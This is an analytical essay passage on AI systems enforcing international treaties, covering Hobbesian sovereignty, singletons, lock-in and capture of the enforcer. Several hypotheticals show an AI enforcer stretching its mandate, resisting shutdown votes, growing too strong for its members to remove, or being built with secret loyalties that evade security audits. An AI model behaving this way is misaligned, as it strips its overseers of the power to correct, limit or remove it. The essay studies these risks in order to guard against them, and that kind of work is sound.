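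Hobbes thought people were better off submitting to a government, because the worst it does to them is "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) compared with the miseries of a civil war. This argument is weaker for states than for people, because a country at peace with its neighbours has a good deal to lose by submitting to a bad enforcer.

Locke also describes how people come to accept unlimited power. Those who have never suffered under a tyrant trust a good and capable ruler without asking for safeguards such as a division of power, and then his successors turn out to be worse. An AI enforcer's successors would be its later versions. After ten years of good rulings from the first version, governments might stop examining the updates closely, although that record would be weak evidence about a version with different training.

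### Limits without a final judge

In many countries, no single person or body has the last word on everything. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a system like that of the United States may escape Hobbes's regress if its rules settle who decides what. The idea of dividing authority by subject is also older than Hobbes. Curran explains that a medieval sovereign was the final authority in a particular area and respect, and that many sovereigns could coexist in one territory. A baron, for example, was sovereign in his own barony. An enforcer with the last word only on carbon would be a sovereign of this kind.

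Rules about who decides what still need something to make those in power follow them. The political scientist Barry Weingast proposed in a 1997 article that a ruler will respect limits on his power if he expects his subjects to resist together when he exceeds them. No higher judge is then necessary, because the ruler would lose more than he gained by exceeding the limits.

Suppose an AI enforcer oversteps its mandate, and that this harms each of two blocs of countries by 3 points on an invented scale. Resisting harms a bloc by 1 point, and the enforcer backs down only if both blocs resist. Each bloc then loses 1 if both resist and 3 if neither does, while a bloc that resists alone loses 4. This is an assurance game, like the one in which the herders needed only confidence in each other, and a bloc does better to resist if it thinks the chance that the other will is above one third. A clear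 limit such as "no authority over imports" helps because both blocs can see when the enforcer has crossed it, and each knows that the other can see it too. With a vague limit, neither bloc can be sure the other agrees that the enforcer has overstepped.

The enforcer could overcome this resistance by dividing the blocs. Suppose it takes 3 from the first bloc and gives 1 to the second. The second bloc now gains 1 by doing nothing and loses 1 by helping the first resist. It may still help if it expects to be the next victim and to need the first bloc's support. In Weingast's model, such mutual defence can last when the players meet repeatedly, but so can an arrangement in which the ruler exploits one group indefinitely with the other's support.

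Competition might also restrain a ruler. Michael Munger, writing for Econlib, cites a 2007 argument by Douglass North, John Wallis and Weingast that rulers do less harm when rivals can replace them. The parties to a treaty could keep a backup judge, an AI from another builder. A backup sanctioner would be harder to keep, since two AIs that could each coerce a great power might start an arms race of their own. *Norberto Bobbio* suggests avoiding a permanent sovereign by having equals take turns ruling and being ruled. Builders in different countries might take turns supplying the treaty's AI, and each builder would have some reason to be fair because another builder's AI would later judge its country.

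### A mandate built into the machine

An AI enforcer might be easier to limit than a king, but it might still judge that it needs more power to do its job. Suppose ten countries each agree to emit no more than 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and an AI measures their emissions and withholds part of the deposit of any country that exceeds the cap. One member, already at the cap, closes steel mills that emit 20 million tonnes and imports the same amount of steel from a country outside the treaty, whose mills emit 30 million tonnes to make it. The member now emits 80 million tonnes, but the world emits 10 million more than before. The AI concludes that the caps cannot work unless it also regulates trade in steel.

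Hobbes's sovereign would be entitled to take power over trade if he needed it to cut emissions, since "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". He would probably need other powers too. Hobbes argues that a sovereign's powers cannot be separated, because a judge is useless without soldiers to carry out his rulings, and soldiers are useless without money to pay them. In the same way, an enforcer with a mandate to cut emissions could start with steel tariffs, then need customs posts to collect them and taxes to fund the posts.

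The parties could try to limit the AI's power by restricting its outputs to an emissions figure for each country and an instruction to the bank holding the deposits. It would then have no means of changing a tariff, whatever it concluded about steel. Before signing, every member could also test a copy on the steel case and thousands of invented disputes, which nobody can do with a future king. The tests would show how the AI handled those cases, but it might still respond differently to a case nobody had thought of.

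If the limit worked, it could leave the treaty unable to do its job. Hobbes lists a ruler's accepting less power than he needs among the diseases of a commonwealth, because he will seem unjust when he takes the rest later, and people may rebel. A state can also regret a limit it sets on itself. The Athenians made it a capital offence to propose renewing the war over the island of Salamis, so Solon had to pretend to be mad and make the proposal in verse. The members of the carbon treaty could amend it more easily, but any amendment to cover imported steel would need the votes of countries that were importing it. The mandate could grow only if governments publicly agreed to extend it.

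### Setting an expiry date

The parties could also make the AI's authority expire after ten years unless they renewed it. Members who disliked what it had done would then not have to organise against it, because its authority would end if the parties failed to agree on renewal.

The enforcer's survival would depend a great deal on how many countries must vote to renew it. Locke thought that a society requiring everyone's consent would not outlast the day it was born, because some people are always absent and the rest have different opinions and interests. If each of the ten countries has a 95 per cent chance of voting to renew, and they decide independently, a unanimous vote succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and the enforcer has a 36 per cent chance of surviving two votes. If seven votes are enough, renewal is almost certain, but three countries that the enforcer treats badly could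 not block it on their own.

An expiry date also weakens the assurance an enforcer is supposed to provide. In the earlier example of the disputed territory, the established power feared what its rival would do in twenty years, once the odds had reversed. An enforcer that might disappear after ten years could not remove that fear. It would also do little to discourage a company from building a steel mill that would run for forty years.

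Hobbes writes that assemblies in danger appoint dictators or protectors for a time, and lose their power to them more often than infant kings lose theirs to regents. A machine could be easier to remove than a Roman dictator, who had to choose to step down, because its builders could make the bank reject its instructions after a set date. But the expiry date would be reliable only if the machine could neither change it nor get the bank's staff to ignore it.

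### Interpreting the mandate

An AI limited to two outputs might still regulate trade, even without controlling customs. The treaty caps each country's emissions, but it may not specify whether the cap covers emissions from the country's territory or from everything its people buy. If the AI adopts the second reading, it adds the foreign mills' 30 million tonnes to the member's 80 million, finds that the member is 10 million tonnes over the cap, and withholds money from its deposit. The country then stops importing the steel.

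Both readings are reasonable, and the AI might have adopted the second honestly. Pehar reads Hobbes's theory as a response to ambiguity in political language, and argues that a community may not need an official body to have the final say on what words mean if shared norms determine their meaning. Shared norms would help the members reject an absurd reading, such as one that counted the carbon dioxide people breathe out, but they would not settle the dispute over steel. The parties could settle that dispute in the treaty only if they foresaw it.

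How the parties pay the enforcer could affect how it interprets their agreement. Hobbes warns that if judges earn more by hearing more cases, people bring more lawsuits and each court tries to take over the others' business. He thinks this does not happen with officials who only carry out decisions, because they cannot create more work for themselves. The official in Törbel who kept half of each fine for extra cows was closer to this kind of official, since the village had fixed the quota. An AI that interpreted the caps and was funded by the penalties would be closer to Hobbes's judges. Developers could create the same problem without any money by training the AI to find as many breaches as possible.

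### Emergencies

An emergency power may outlast its expiry date if it has made enough members richer. Suppose imports of foreign steel double in a year, and the members vote to let the AI control these imports for two years. Steelmakers inside the treaty expand behind the new barriers and hire more workers. When the two years are up, their governments want the controls to continue, and the countries that sell steel want them to end. The enforcer now has allies it didn't seek, as it did in the example with two blocs.

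The members would also rely on the AI's figures to decide whether an emergency existed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government a plan to pay off its debt, knowing that the government won't follow it exactly. The economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho thinks the yogurt is better understood as the people who would gain power from AI, but the story also fits an adviser whose authority depends on its advice. The carbon treaty's members could reduce the risk by getting their figures from an agency that would gain no power in an emergency.

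### Switching it off

A state facing a large penalty might prefer disabling the enforcer to obeying it. An enforcer able to coerce the strongest state would therefore have to resist that state's attempts to switch it off, but still shut down when the members as a group told it to. Suppose a shutdown needs seven votes out of ten. Seven countries vote for it, and the other three say that a great power threatened two of the seven. If the AI investigates, it is judging a case about its own removal. If it only counts the votes, anyone who can coerce enough governments can shut it down. The shutdown rule was supposed to limit the enforcer without a separate judge, but it needs one to decide whether votes were coerced. Hobbes raised the same problem about limiting a sovereign by agreement, since no judge stands above the sovereign to decide whether the agreement was broken.

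The members would also have to remain stronger together than the enforcer. Hobbes ridicules the idea of a king who is greater than each of his subjects but less than all of them combined, because he thinks that subjects acting together are a single person whom the king represents. States that sign a carbon treaty do not become a single person, so the arrangement makes sense for them if they can achieve it. Suppose the strongest of the ten has 40 per cent of their combined strength. An enforcer with strength equal to 50 per cent of that total could coerce it, and the other nine, with 60 per cent, could still remove the enforcer. But if the strongest state has 60 per cent, the other nine could not remove an enforcer strong enough to coerce it unless that state helped them. Real power is harder to add up than this, and an AI that kept improving might eventually become stronger than all ten together,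 which could make its rule permanent.

### Whether the AI would keep to its limits

These safeguards depend on an AI staying within the limits its builders set. The developers of the carbon treaty's AI could train it for a single job and give it few tools. If it could only send instructions about deposits, a bank might be able to reverse even its worst mistake.

An enforcer with power over states would be harder to confine. An AI that could compel a great power to close its data centres would probably need to be good at breaking into computers or directing weapons, and it could use those abilities outside its mandate. A company can shut down an AI that exceeds its instructions as long as the company controls the computers the AI runs on. Treaty members could not count on being able to shut down an enforcer built to withstand the strongest of them.

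## Whether a limited enforcer becomes a singleton, and what that would risk

An enforcer that the treaty's members could no longer remove might be a singleton, even if it never exceeded its mandate. Bostrom uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and who holds which territory. It can have these powers without using them.

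### Three enforcers

Suppose ten countries sign a treaty limiting their weapons and give an AI one of three sets of powers.

| What the AI can do | Could it stop the members from removing it? | What does it control? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish its findings | No, they can ignore it or stop paying for it | Nothing | No |
| Seize deposits | No, they can stop depositing or get the bank to refuse | The money on deposit | No |
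| Disarm any state | Not while the members are stronger together than it is | Which states can defend themselves | Not yet |

The third AI can become a singleton without acquiring any weapons. Take the earlier case in which the strongest state has 40 per cent of the members' combined strength and the enforcer has strength equal to 50 per cent. The enforcer catches the strongest state cheating and disarms it. The other nine states have 60 per cent, so they can still remove the enforcer. Later it disarms a second state for cheating, which had 15 per cent. The remaining eight have 45 per cent and can no longer remove the enforcer, though it has done only what the treaty required. If the treaty required everyone to disarm completely, the enforcer would reach the same position even if nobody ever cheated.

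A narrow mandate does not keep an enforcer from becoming a singleton. Once no group of states could resist the enforcer, it could also dictate their borders and taxes, whether or not it ever did. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a singleton might strictly limit itself to upholding certain rules that states had set by treaty. The AI that seizes deposits could also become a singleton if countries kept so much money with it that none could pay their soldiers without the AI's approval.

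An enforcer could be a singleton without being bad. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and his examples include a democratic world republic. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is why people want an enforcer. Critics have to explain what would go wrong even if nobody seized the enforcer and it never tried to rule.

### One mistake everywhere

Suppose twenty fisheries each have their own manager, and each manager has a 5 per cent chance of badly overestimating the stock and ruining the fishery. On average one fishery collapses, and the chance of losing all twenty is practically zero if the managers err independently. If one AI with the same 5 per cent chance of error manages all twenty, and its error affects every fishery, the average is still one collapse, but there is a 5 per cent chance of losing all twenty at once.

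This is worse if losing every fishery would do more than twenty times the harm of losing one, which it probably would. When one fishery fails, people can buy fish from elsewhere, and the surviving stocks may help to restock it. Bostrom describes the problem as having all the eggs in one basket. A state can also turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation does too.

The AI could be much more accurate than the managers and still be the riskier choice. If its chance of error were 1 per cent, the average loss would fall to a fifth of a fishery, but there would still be a 1 per cent chance of losing every fishery.

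### No rival and no exit

Bostrom points out that when a state has a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions may also reach it, and their success may inspire its people to demand reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to affect it in these ways.

Immanuel Kant had a similar worry in the 1790s. In *Perpetual Peace*, he accepts that in theory states should submit to common laws, as individuals do, and eventually form a world republic. Since states do not want that, he settles for a "negative surrogate", an alliance that prevents war but is always in danger of failing. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant also thought a world state would be more prone to despotism than an ordinary one. Kant feared "a soulless despotism" that would finally decay into anarchy. He believed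 that the danger of war restrains despots, because a ruler needs wealth to be strong and people produce little wealth without freedom. A world ruler would have no rival states to be strong against. Fang adds that citizens, whose public criticism Kant relied on to keep rulers in check, would lose interest in decisions made so far from their own lives.

Pauline Kleingeld instead reads Kant as objecting only to a world state created by violence. Fang replies that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs, not on how it began. On either reading, Kant had in mind a state that governed everything. Countries under a carbon treaty would still compete over almost everything else, so his argument barely applies to an enforcer of carbon limits. It applies better to an enforcer that makes war impossible. If rulers tolerate freedom partly to keep up with armed rivals, such an enforcer would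 remove that reason in every country at once, though trade competition might still give them some reason to tolerate it.

In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan similarly observes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Killing within the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, China became freer after Mao, and Hitler lost a war. Caplan thinks that such a regime can last only if it finds reliable successors, but that while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. He therefore most fears movement towards world government and a technology that solves the problem of succession.

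An AI enforcer that no state could resist might bring both, because a machine does not die and needs no heirs. But the regimes Caplan describes controlled almost every part of people's lives. An AI that counts missiles would not do that unless someone used it that way. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would lose a common excuse for emergency powers.

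In the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Countries would have the same problem under an enforcer they could not leave. Yet supporters of an enforcer cannot easily allow withdrawal, because countries can use it to escape their obligations. Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by withdrawing, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Banning withdrawal would prevent this, but it would also trap a country whose complaint against the enforcer was justified.

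### How long it could last

Bostrom says a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology let it stop internal challengers. This would be an extreme form of lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. Past rulers also aimed at permanence, but their officials died, changed their minds or disagreed about what the founder had meant.

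Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove these causes of change. A computer can check copies of a file against one another and correct any errors, so an AI's goals could stay exactly the same for a thousand years. They conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by sufficiently capable AIs, and gave it the power to defend itself, it could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. States that created an enforcer able to disarm any of them would be doing something very similar.

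*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes "treaty bots" that verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties among its examples of how AI could lock in decisions. It adds that a global government's constitution might last for an extremely long time if AI protected it and no other states competed with it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists institutions enforced by advanced AI among several developments that it considers fairly likely within our lifetimes and that would have extremely lasting effects. It presents this as partly good news, because people who shape such institutions early could predictably improve the distant future.

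Lock-in can do harm even if the original terms were sensible, nobody has captured the AI, and it makes no mistakes. Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, and any amendment requires every member's consent. Two centuries later, the ice sheets are collapsing and nearly every country wants to try it, but one country with a newly mild climate refuses to lift the ban, so the AI goes on enforcing it.

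Small risks also add up if nobody can correct a failure. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias about whether a world government might one day destroy everyone, a reader assumed the yearly chance was the same as an individual's chance of suicide, about 13 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of avoiding destruction is 98.7 per cent over a century but only 26 per cent over 10,000 years. There is no particular reason to expect governments to fail at that rate, and another reader objected that political moods do not jump to extremes at random. But the calculation shows that a yearly risk too small to notice in one lifetime can make failure the most likely outcome of an arrangement meant to last for ever.

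### Diversity, expiry dates and separate enforcers

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it so that they could learn from one another. A fisheries enforcer, for instance, might let five regions follow different catch rules and compare the results. This would protect against honest mistakes, but it would be less useful against a bad singleton, which might not want people to see that another region was doing better.

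The enforcer could be a diverse group of AIs that police one another, like Hendrycks's. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says such a group would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful AI if its members had different goals. But it warns that power could become concentrated in a few members, or that the whole system could break down.

An expiry date would limit how long a bad enforcer could last. It would work well for the AI that seizes deposits, but it would be least effective against an enforcer strong enough to ignore it.

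The parties could also create separate enforcers for separate agreements. If fisheries, carbon and missiles each have an AI with an independent 5 per cent chance of going bad, the chance that at least one goes bad rises to about 14 per cent, but the chance that all three do is roughly 1 in 8,000. This protection largely disappears if all three run copies of the same model. It is also limited because an AI that can disarm any state can probably shut down the fisheries AI as well. The risk of the worst outcomes therefore depends mainly on the missile enforcer's 5 per cent chance of going bad.

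These replies all work better for weak enforcers than for strong ones. An AI that counts fish or holds deposits can be temporary and one of several different systems. But one that could disarm a great power might override any of those arrangements, and whether its builders could stop it would depend on the limits they had put on it.

### Hanson's doubts and the danger of doing nothing

A defender of the strong enforcer can answer that all of humanity is already exposed to shared risks without one. A large nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it, and people could not escape a ruined climate by moving to another country. Some catastrophes would be as permanent as any lock-in. Rival states can learn better ways of governing from one another, but this is an advantage only as long as they do not destroy one another.

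The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such dangers justify much more central control. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he discusses Bostrom's hypothesis about "black ball" inventions, which Bostrom proposed without claiming it was true. Bostrom said little about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance because he thought people already knew them. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look equally hard for new ways it could go wrong. He also worries that extreme cases are a poor guide to policy, because some unlikely disasters call for more governance and others for less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard.

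Hanson also says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage over time. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, a nuclear weapon scored about the same as an AK-47, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants worldwide surveillance to catch lone attackers. It is less of a challenge to an enforcer over states, because several governments can already each destroy many cities.

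Caplan thinks people have often exaggerated the need for drastic remedies. "Few problems turned out to be as 'intolerable' as they seemed", he writes in Econlib (2008), and he suggests that uniting the world against a threat may be more dangerous than the threat. The historical evidence is biased, though, because people can only look back on the problems they survived.

### How safe the enforcer would have to be

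To compare the risks, count a good outcome as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe without an enforcer, *r* the chance of catastrophe with a good enforcer, *b* the chance that the enforcer turns out bad, and *v* the value of living under a bad one. Without an enforcer, the expected value is 1 − *q*. With one, it is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) + *bv*.

Setting the second above the first and rearranging shows that the enforcer is better only if

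*b* < (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r* − *v*).

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe without an enforcer (*q*) | With a good one (*r*) | Value of a bad one (*v*) | The enforcer is better if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.03 |

If a bad enforcer is exactly as bad as the catastrophe, and a good one prevents the catastrophe completely, the parties should choose the smaller risk. A negative *v* means that a bad enforcer would be worse than the catastrophe. Caplan has written that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and someone who agrees should demand a much safer enforcer. A *v* of 0.5 might describe an enforcer that makes the world poorer and duller, or one that the parties remove after a few bad decades. The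 parties could then accept a 40 per cent chance of the enforcer going bad. Being able to remove the enforcer can therefore matter as much as making it reliable.

An enforcer with weapons should still be compared with the best alternative. So if an AI that only published its findings would reduce *q* from 0.2 to 0.12, the armed enforcer's limit in the second row would fall from 0.13 to 0.08.

Nobody has a good estimate of *b*, and the published guesses are too loose to settle whether an enforcer would be worth having. Somin guessed on The Volokh Conspiracy that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%", which could put *b* on either side of most of the limits in the table. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.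 His figure already includes the possibility that no world government ever forms, so the risk it implies for one that does form is higher. That risk would be 20 per cent if the chance of a world government were one in four, and 10 per cent if it were one in two. With *q* at 0.2 and *v* at −0.5, an enforcer would be too dangerous at 20 per cent but worth having at 10 per cent.

The answer can also change with the length of time considered. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year without an enforcer, and an enforcer would prevent the catastrophe but has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of going permanently bad. With *v* still at −0.5, the enforcer is worth having over a century, when *b* is about 10 per cent and the limit is about 12 per cent, but not over a thousand years, when *b* is about 63 per cent and the limit is about 58 per cent. This is a strong reason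 to want an enforcer that later generations can dismiss.

### The value of waiting

The formula compares creating the enforcer now with never creating it, but the parties could also wait, learn more, and still create it later. An enforcer they cannot remove would stay in place even if they later learned that creating it was a mistake.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *r* is 0, *v* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.10. Creating the enforcer now is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and never creating it is worth 0.80, so creating it looks right. But suppose also that ten more years of testing would expose half of the bad designs without rejecting any good ones, and that 2 percentage points of the 20 per cent risk of catastrophe fall within those ten years. If the parties wait and create the enforcer only if the tests find nothing wrong, the expected value rises to about 0.90. Waiting is better than creating it now as long as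 the risk of catastrophe during the delay is below about 7 per cent.

That result depends on how much the tests can reveal. If they expose only a fifth of the bad designs, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk during the delay is below about 3 per cent. Tests on a weak AI may miss the faults that would matter most, which appear only once it is stronger than the states it polices. The parties might learn more by letting an AI publish findings for some years and then letting it seize deposits, since they could reverse either step. They would still have to decide whether to give it the weapons before seeing how it behaved with them.

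## Turnkey totalitarianism and the seizure of the enforcement system

An AI enforcer is captured when a person, state or faction gains control of it and uses it for their own ends. This can happen without any fault in the AI, and an enforcer that obeys more reliably is more useful to whoever seizes it. Ten more years of testing might convince the parties that the enforcer follows its instructions, but they would still not know who will be giving those instructions in thirty years.

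### A remark about a data centre

In 2012 the journalist James Bamford reported in *Wired* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States government, was building a $2 billion data centre in Utah. He interviewed William Binney, a former NSA mathematician who had largely automated the agency's worldwide eavesdropping. According to EFF (2012), a digital rights group that was suing the agency, Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". A turnkey building is ready to use when the buyer receives it. Binney was warning that a government would have little left to do to make the United States totalitarian.

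Binney gave the location of the NSA's taps as an example. He said the agency could have placed them on the coast, where the international cables come ashore, and collected only the international communications that the law then let it intercept. It instead chose switching stations around the country, which also carry most domestic traffic. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had neither the authority nor the equipment to collect that kind of information inside the United States. EFF disputed this, citing its evidence of a monitoring centre in an AT&T building in San Francisco. If Binney was right, the agency had built far more capacity than its lawful task needed.

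Bostrom also used the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" in his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, an AI looks for signs that the wearer is preparing an act of mass destruction, and officers review whatever it flags. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused until a dangerous invention appeared. But Bostrom concedes that building such a system "means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to use it for totalitarian rule. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. They might respect that rule for many years, but less scrupulous successors would inherit the cameras.

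The argument against an AI enforcer has the same steps. Equipment outlasts the intentions of the people who install it. Control of it can change hands through an election, a coup, a theft or an invasion. Whoever gains control then only has to change what the system looks for and whom it punishes, which takes much less work than building it did.

Some invented numbers show why the last step matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that power passes to someone who would use such a system to rule without limits. If the system already exists, the chance of such rule beginning within 50 years is about 39 per cent. If such a ruler would have to build the system first, and only one in ten would manage it before losing power, the chance is about 5 per cent.

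The last step is the easiest to dispute, because new instructions alone can't turn a machine that counts missile silos into one that reads private letters. The argument holds to the extent that the enforcer can do more than its agreement requires, as the NSA's taps apparently could.

### A population register and a wiretapping system

Jacobus Lentz, a civil servant in The Hague, worked to perfect a population register and an identity card that would cover everyone in the Netherlands. Bulmash's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities* describes how the German occupation authorities adapted his work to create a central register of Jews. A much smaller share of Jews survived in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France.

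It is uncertain how much of this difference the register explains, since organised resistance also began earlier in Belgium and France. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, distinguishes the claim that registration was essential to the persecution, which many historians accept, from the claim that it was a useful aid. The argument about turnkey systems depends only on the weaker claim, because a register that makes persecution faster and more thorough is dangerous even if the persecution could have happened without it.

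The Netherlands lost control of its register to an invader, but outsiders got into American surveillance systems while their owners were still running them. American law requires telephone companies to build systems that let the authorities lawfully intercept calls. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American telecom companies and breached several companies' systems for handling wiretap requests. In a joint statement, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, blamed hackers affiliated with China. They said the hackers had copied some of the information covered by court-ordered requests and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The privacy group EPIC (2025) says that experts had warned for years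 about the dangers of building such a system.

The hackers spied on people but did not gain the power to govern them, so the case is better evidence that outsiders can steal a surveillance system's contents than that they can use the system to govern. An AI enforcer would be a more tempting target, because a state that broke into it might learn every other party's secrets at once or hide its own violations of the agreement. Neither case shows how often such abuses happen, and many countries keep population registers that nobody has ever used for persecution.

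### Ruling without helpers

The German occupiers needed many people to keep lists, make arrests and run trains, and any of them could have refused or deliberately worked badly. Rulers have always depended on this kind of cooperation. Suppose a would-be dictator needs ten commanders to obey him, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If ten copies of an AI replace the commanders, the dictator needs to control only that AI, because the copies would probably all respond to an order in the same way.

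*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) develops this argument by describing three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that pass security tests and act on those loyalties only after a military has deployed them. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

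An AI enforcer strong enough to coerce a great power could help someone seize power. It would replace troops who might refuse to act. Its builders would have a strong motive to make it secretly loyal to them, since every party would let it into its military bases. And if the agreement stopped everyone else from developing AI that strong, only the people running the enforcer would have access to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable ones, and buying AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. The parties to a treaty could do all of this, but sharing the enforcer's abilities more widely would also give more states the means to resist it.

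In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar later described a scenario in which a small group seizes power without a coup. Elections continue and people are content because they are getting richer, but the group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes. An enforcer could fall under similar control if the same few experts chose its data, wrote its updates and explained its rulings to ministers. The other parties would not be able to identify a moment when someone had seized it.

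AI also makes surveillance cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems extend the reach of existing authoritarian practices rather than creating new ones, reduce their cost and obscure who is accountable for them. It adds that such practices also occur outside authoritarian states, and mentions predictive policing by several American police departments. In Bostrom's panopticon, human officers still review what the AI flags and decide what to do. Those officers could leak what they saw or refuse to report a dissident. A government could save money by replacing them with a second AI, but this would remove that check.

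*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that any of this would make autocrats safe. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because AI has no honour, commitment or willingness to sacrifice, and that rulers will be unable to predict or punish their machines. It also predicts that rulers will face more discontented citizens as AI takes over people's work. This may be right about the longer term, but a regime could do enormous harm before it failed. The objection also does not help the case for an AI enforcer. If nobody can make an AI obey reliably, the parties should not arm one, because it might exceed its mandate. An AI that does obey reliably will probably also obey a usurper who gets hold of its instructions, unless its builders have trained it to refuse him.

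### Whom each agreement has to watch

Some agreements need an enforcer that can see into people's homes, but most do not.

| Agreement | What the enforcer must watch | How soon it must act | What capture would give someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon treaty | Power stations, factories and national fuel use | Months or years | The power to penalise rival economies |
| Fishery | Boats and ports | Within the season | Boats' positions and control of quotas |
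| Missile treaty | Factories, bases and launchers | Before a cheater gains a decisive lead | Military secrets, and any weapons the enforcer has |
| Ban on small-scale biological weapons | Laboratories and suppliers, or everybody | Perhaps within hours or days | Possibly a record of everyone's private life |

A carbon treaty is the least worrying case. Bostrom observes that dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, so governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. The enforcer can work from national figures, such as how much coal a country burned last year, without monitoring individuals. If a government met its national cap by giving every citizen a personal carbon allowance, it would have to track what people bought. But the treaty would not require such allowances, and the parties could forbid the enforcer to receive the purchase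 records.

A fishery enforcer has to act faster because a fleet can ruin a stock in a few seasons, but it still needs only the positions of boats and the weight of their catches. Tracking a thousand small boats would reveal more about individual people than tracking ten company trawlers, which is a reason to leave enforcement in inshore waters to the fishers who already watch one another there.

The main danger in enforcing a missile treaty is that someone could seize the enforcer's means of force. Whoever captured a machine able to disarm any state might conquer their rivals without ever monitoring those rivals' citizens, whereas capturing a machine that inspected bases would give them secrets. Bostrom is unsure that domestic surveillance would help with dangers of this kind at all. It might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just as plausibly worsen conflict between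 states, because stronger control over citizens has helped modern states tax, conscript and spread propaganda for their bloodiest wars.

The hardest case is a biological weapon that one person could make and that could kill billions. Penalties would not stop everyone, because some people would be willing to die in the attempt. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The authorities would have to find each of them before they finished the weapon. Even a country whose constitution protects privacy could not opt out, because an attack prepared there could kill people everywhere. An agreement among states would therefore have to provide for monitoring every citizen.

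As with rare treaty cheats, false alarms would far outnumber real plotters even if the system were very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million, or about 1,000 for each of the 8,000 plotters. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to achieve that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

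Most biological risks may not require anything so extreme. Bostrom also proposes checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that nobody could buy a machine to make it at home. An enforcer that monitored those companies and laboratories would watch thousands of places instead of billions of people. These measures would fail if somebody found a way to make a biological weapon from ordinary materials.

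### Limiting what anyone can see or do

One safeguard is "structured transparency", Bostrom's term for designing a system so that it gives each decision-maker only the information they legitimately need and operates only with the permission of several independent parties. A fisheries enforcer could report that a boat had exceeded its quota without revealing where it had been fishing. The one-word missile inspector works the same way. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a surveillance system that works well and resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

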